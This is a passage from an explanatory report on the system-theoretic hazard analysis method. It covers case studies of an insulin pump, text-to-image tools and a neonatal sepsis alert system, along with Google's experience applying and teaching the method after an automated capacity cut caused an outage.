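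Rismani and colleagues applied the method to an insulin pump that adjusts its own doses, tools that artists use to turn text into pictures, and a Dutch system that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Their list of losses for the sepsis system includes injury or death and loss of patient privacy. They also identified a hazard that testing the model alone could miss. Even if the model passed an audit for accuracy or fairness, a doctor who trusted it too much or misread its alarm could make a fatal mistake. Missing feedback between teams was a common problem in all three cases, for example when one group built a model on data that another had collected earlier.

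The work takes a lot of time. For the insulin pump, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. For the picture tools, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The result also depends on the analysts' values. If nobody lists discrimination as a loss, the analysts won't look for its causes in the later steps, although anyone who reads the list can at least see the omission. Rismani and colleagues recommend having several different analysts compare their results. They did not test whether their own analyses reduced harm.

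More evidence comes from everyday use at Google, although the company's own staff reported it and it mainly concerns software failures. In 2021, a program that adjusts how much computing capacity each service may use received a figure far too low for an important service. It worked as designed and scheduled a cut. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could stop a mistaken cut, but nobody received a warning, and the cut caused a major outage. According to the engineers, analyses of some of Google's most complex systems each took weeks and uncovered hundreds of ways something could go wrong. They don't report how many of these would have caused an outage, or how many a method requiring less work would have found.

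Google has continued to use the method. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) reports that one engineer has applied it and a related method for investigating accidents to dozens of critical internal systems over five years. But the method is hard to teach. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of the registrants came. Most attendees enjoyed it but didn't then try the method on their own systems. He also says that beginners need guidance from someone with experience, so the company with the screening system should expect to pay for an expert as well as a course.
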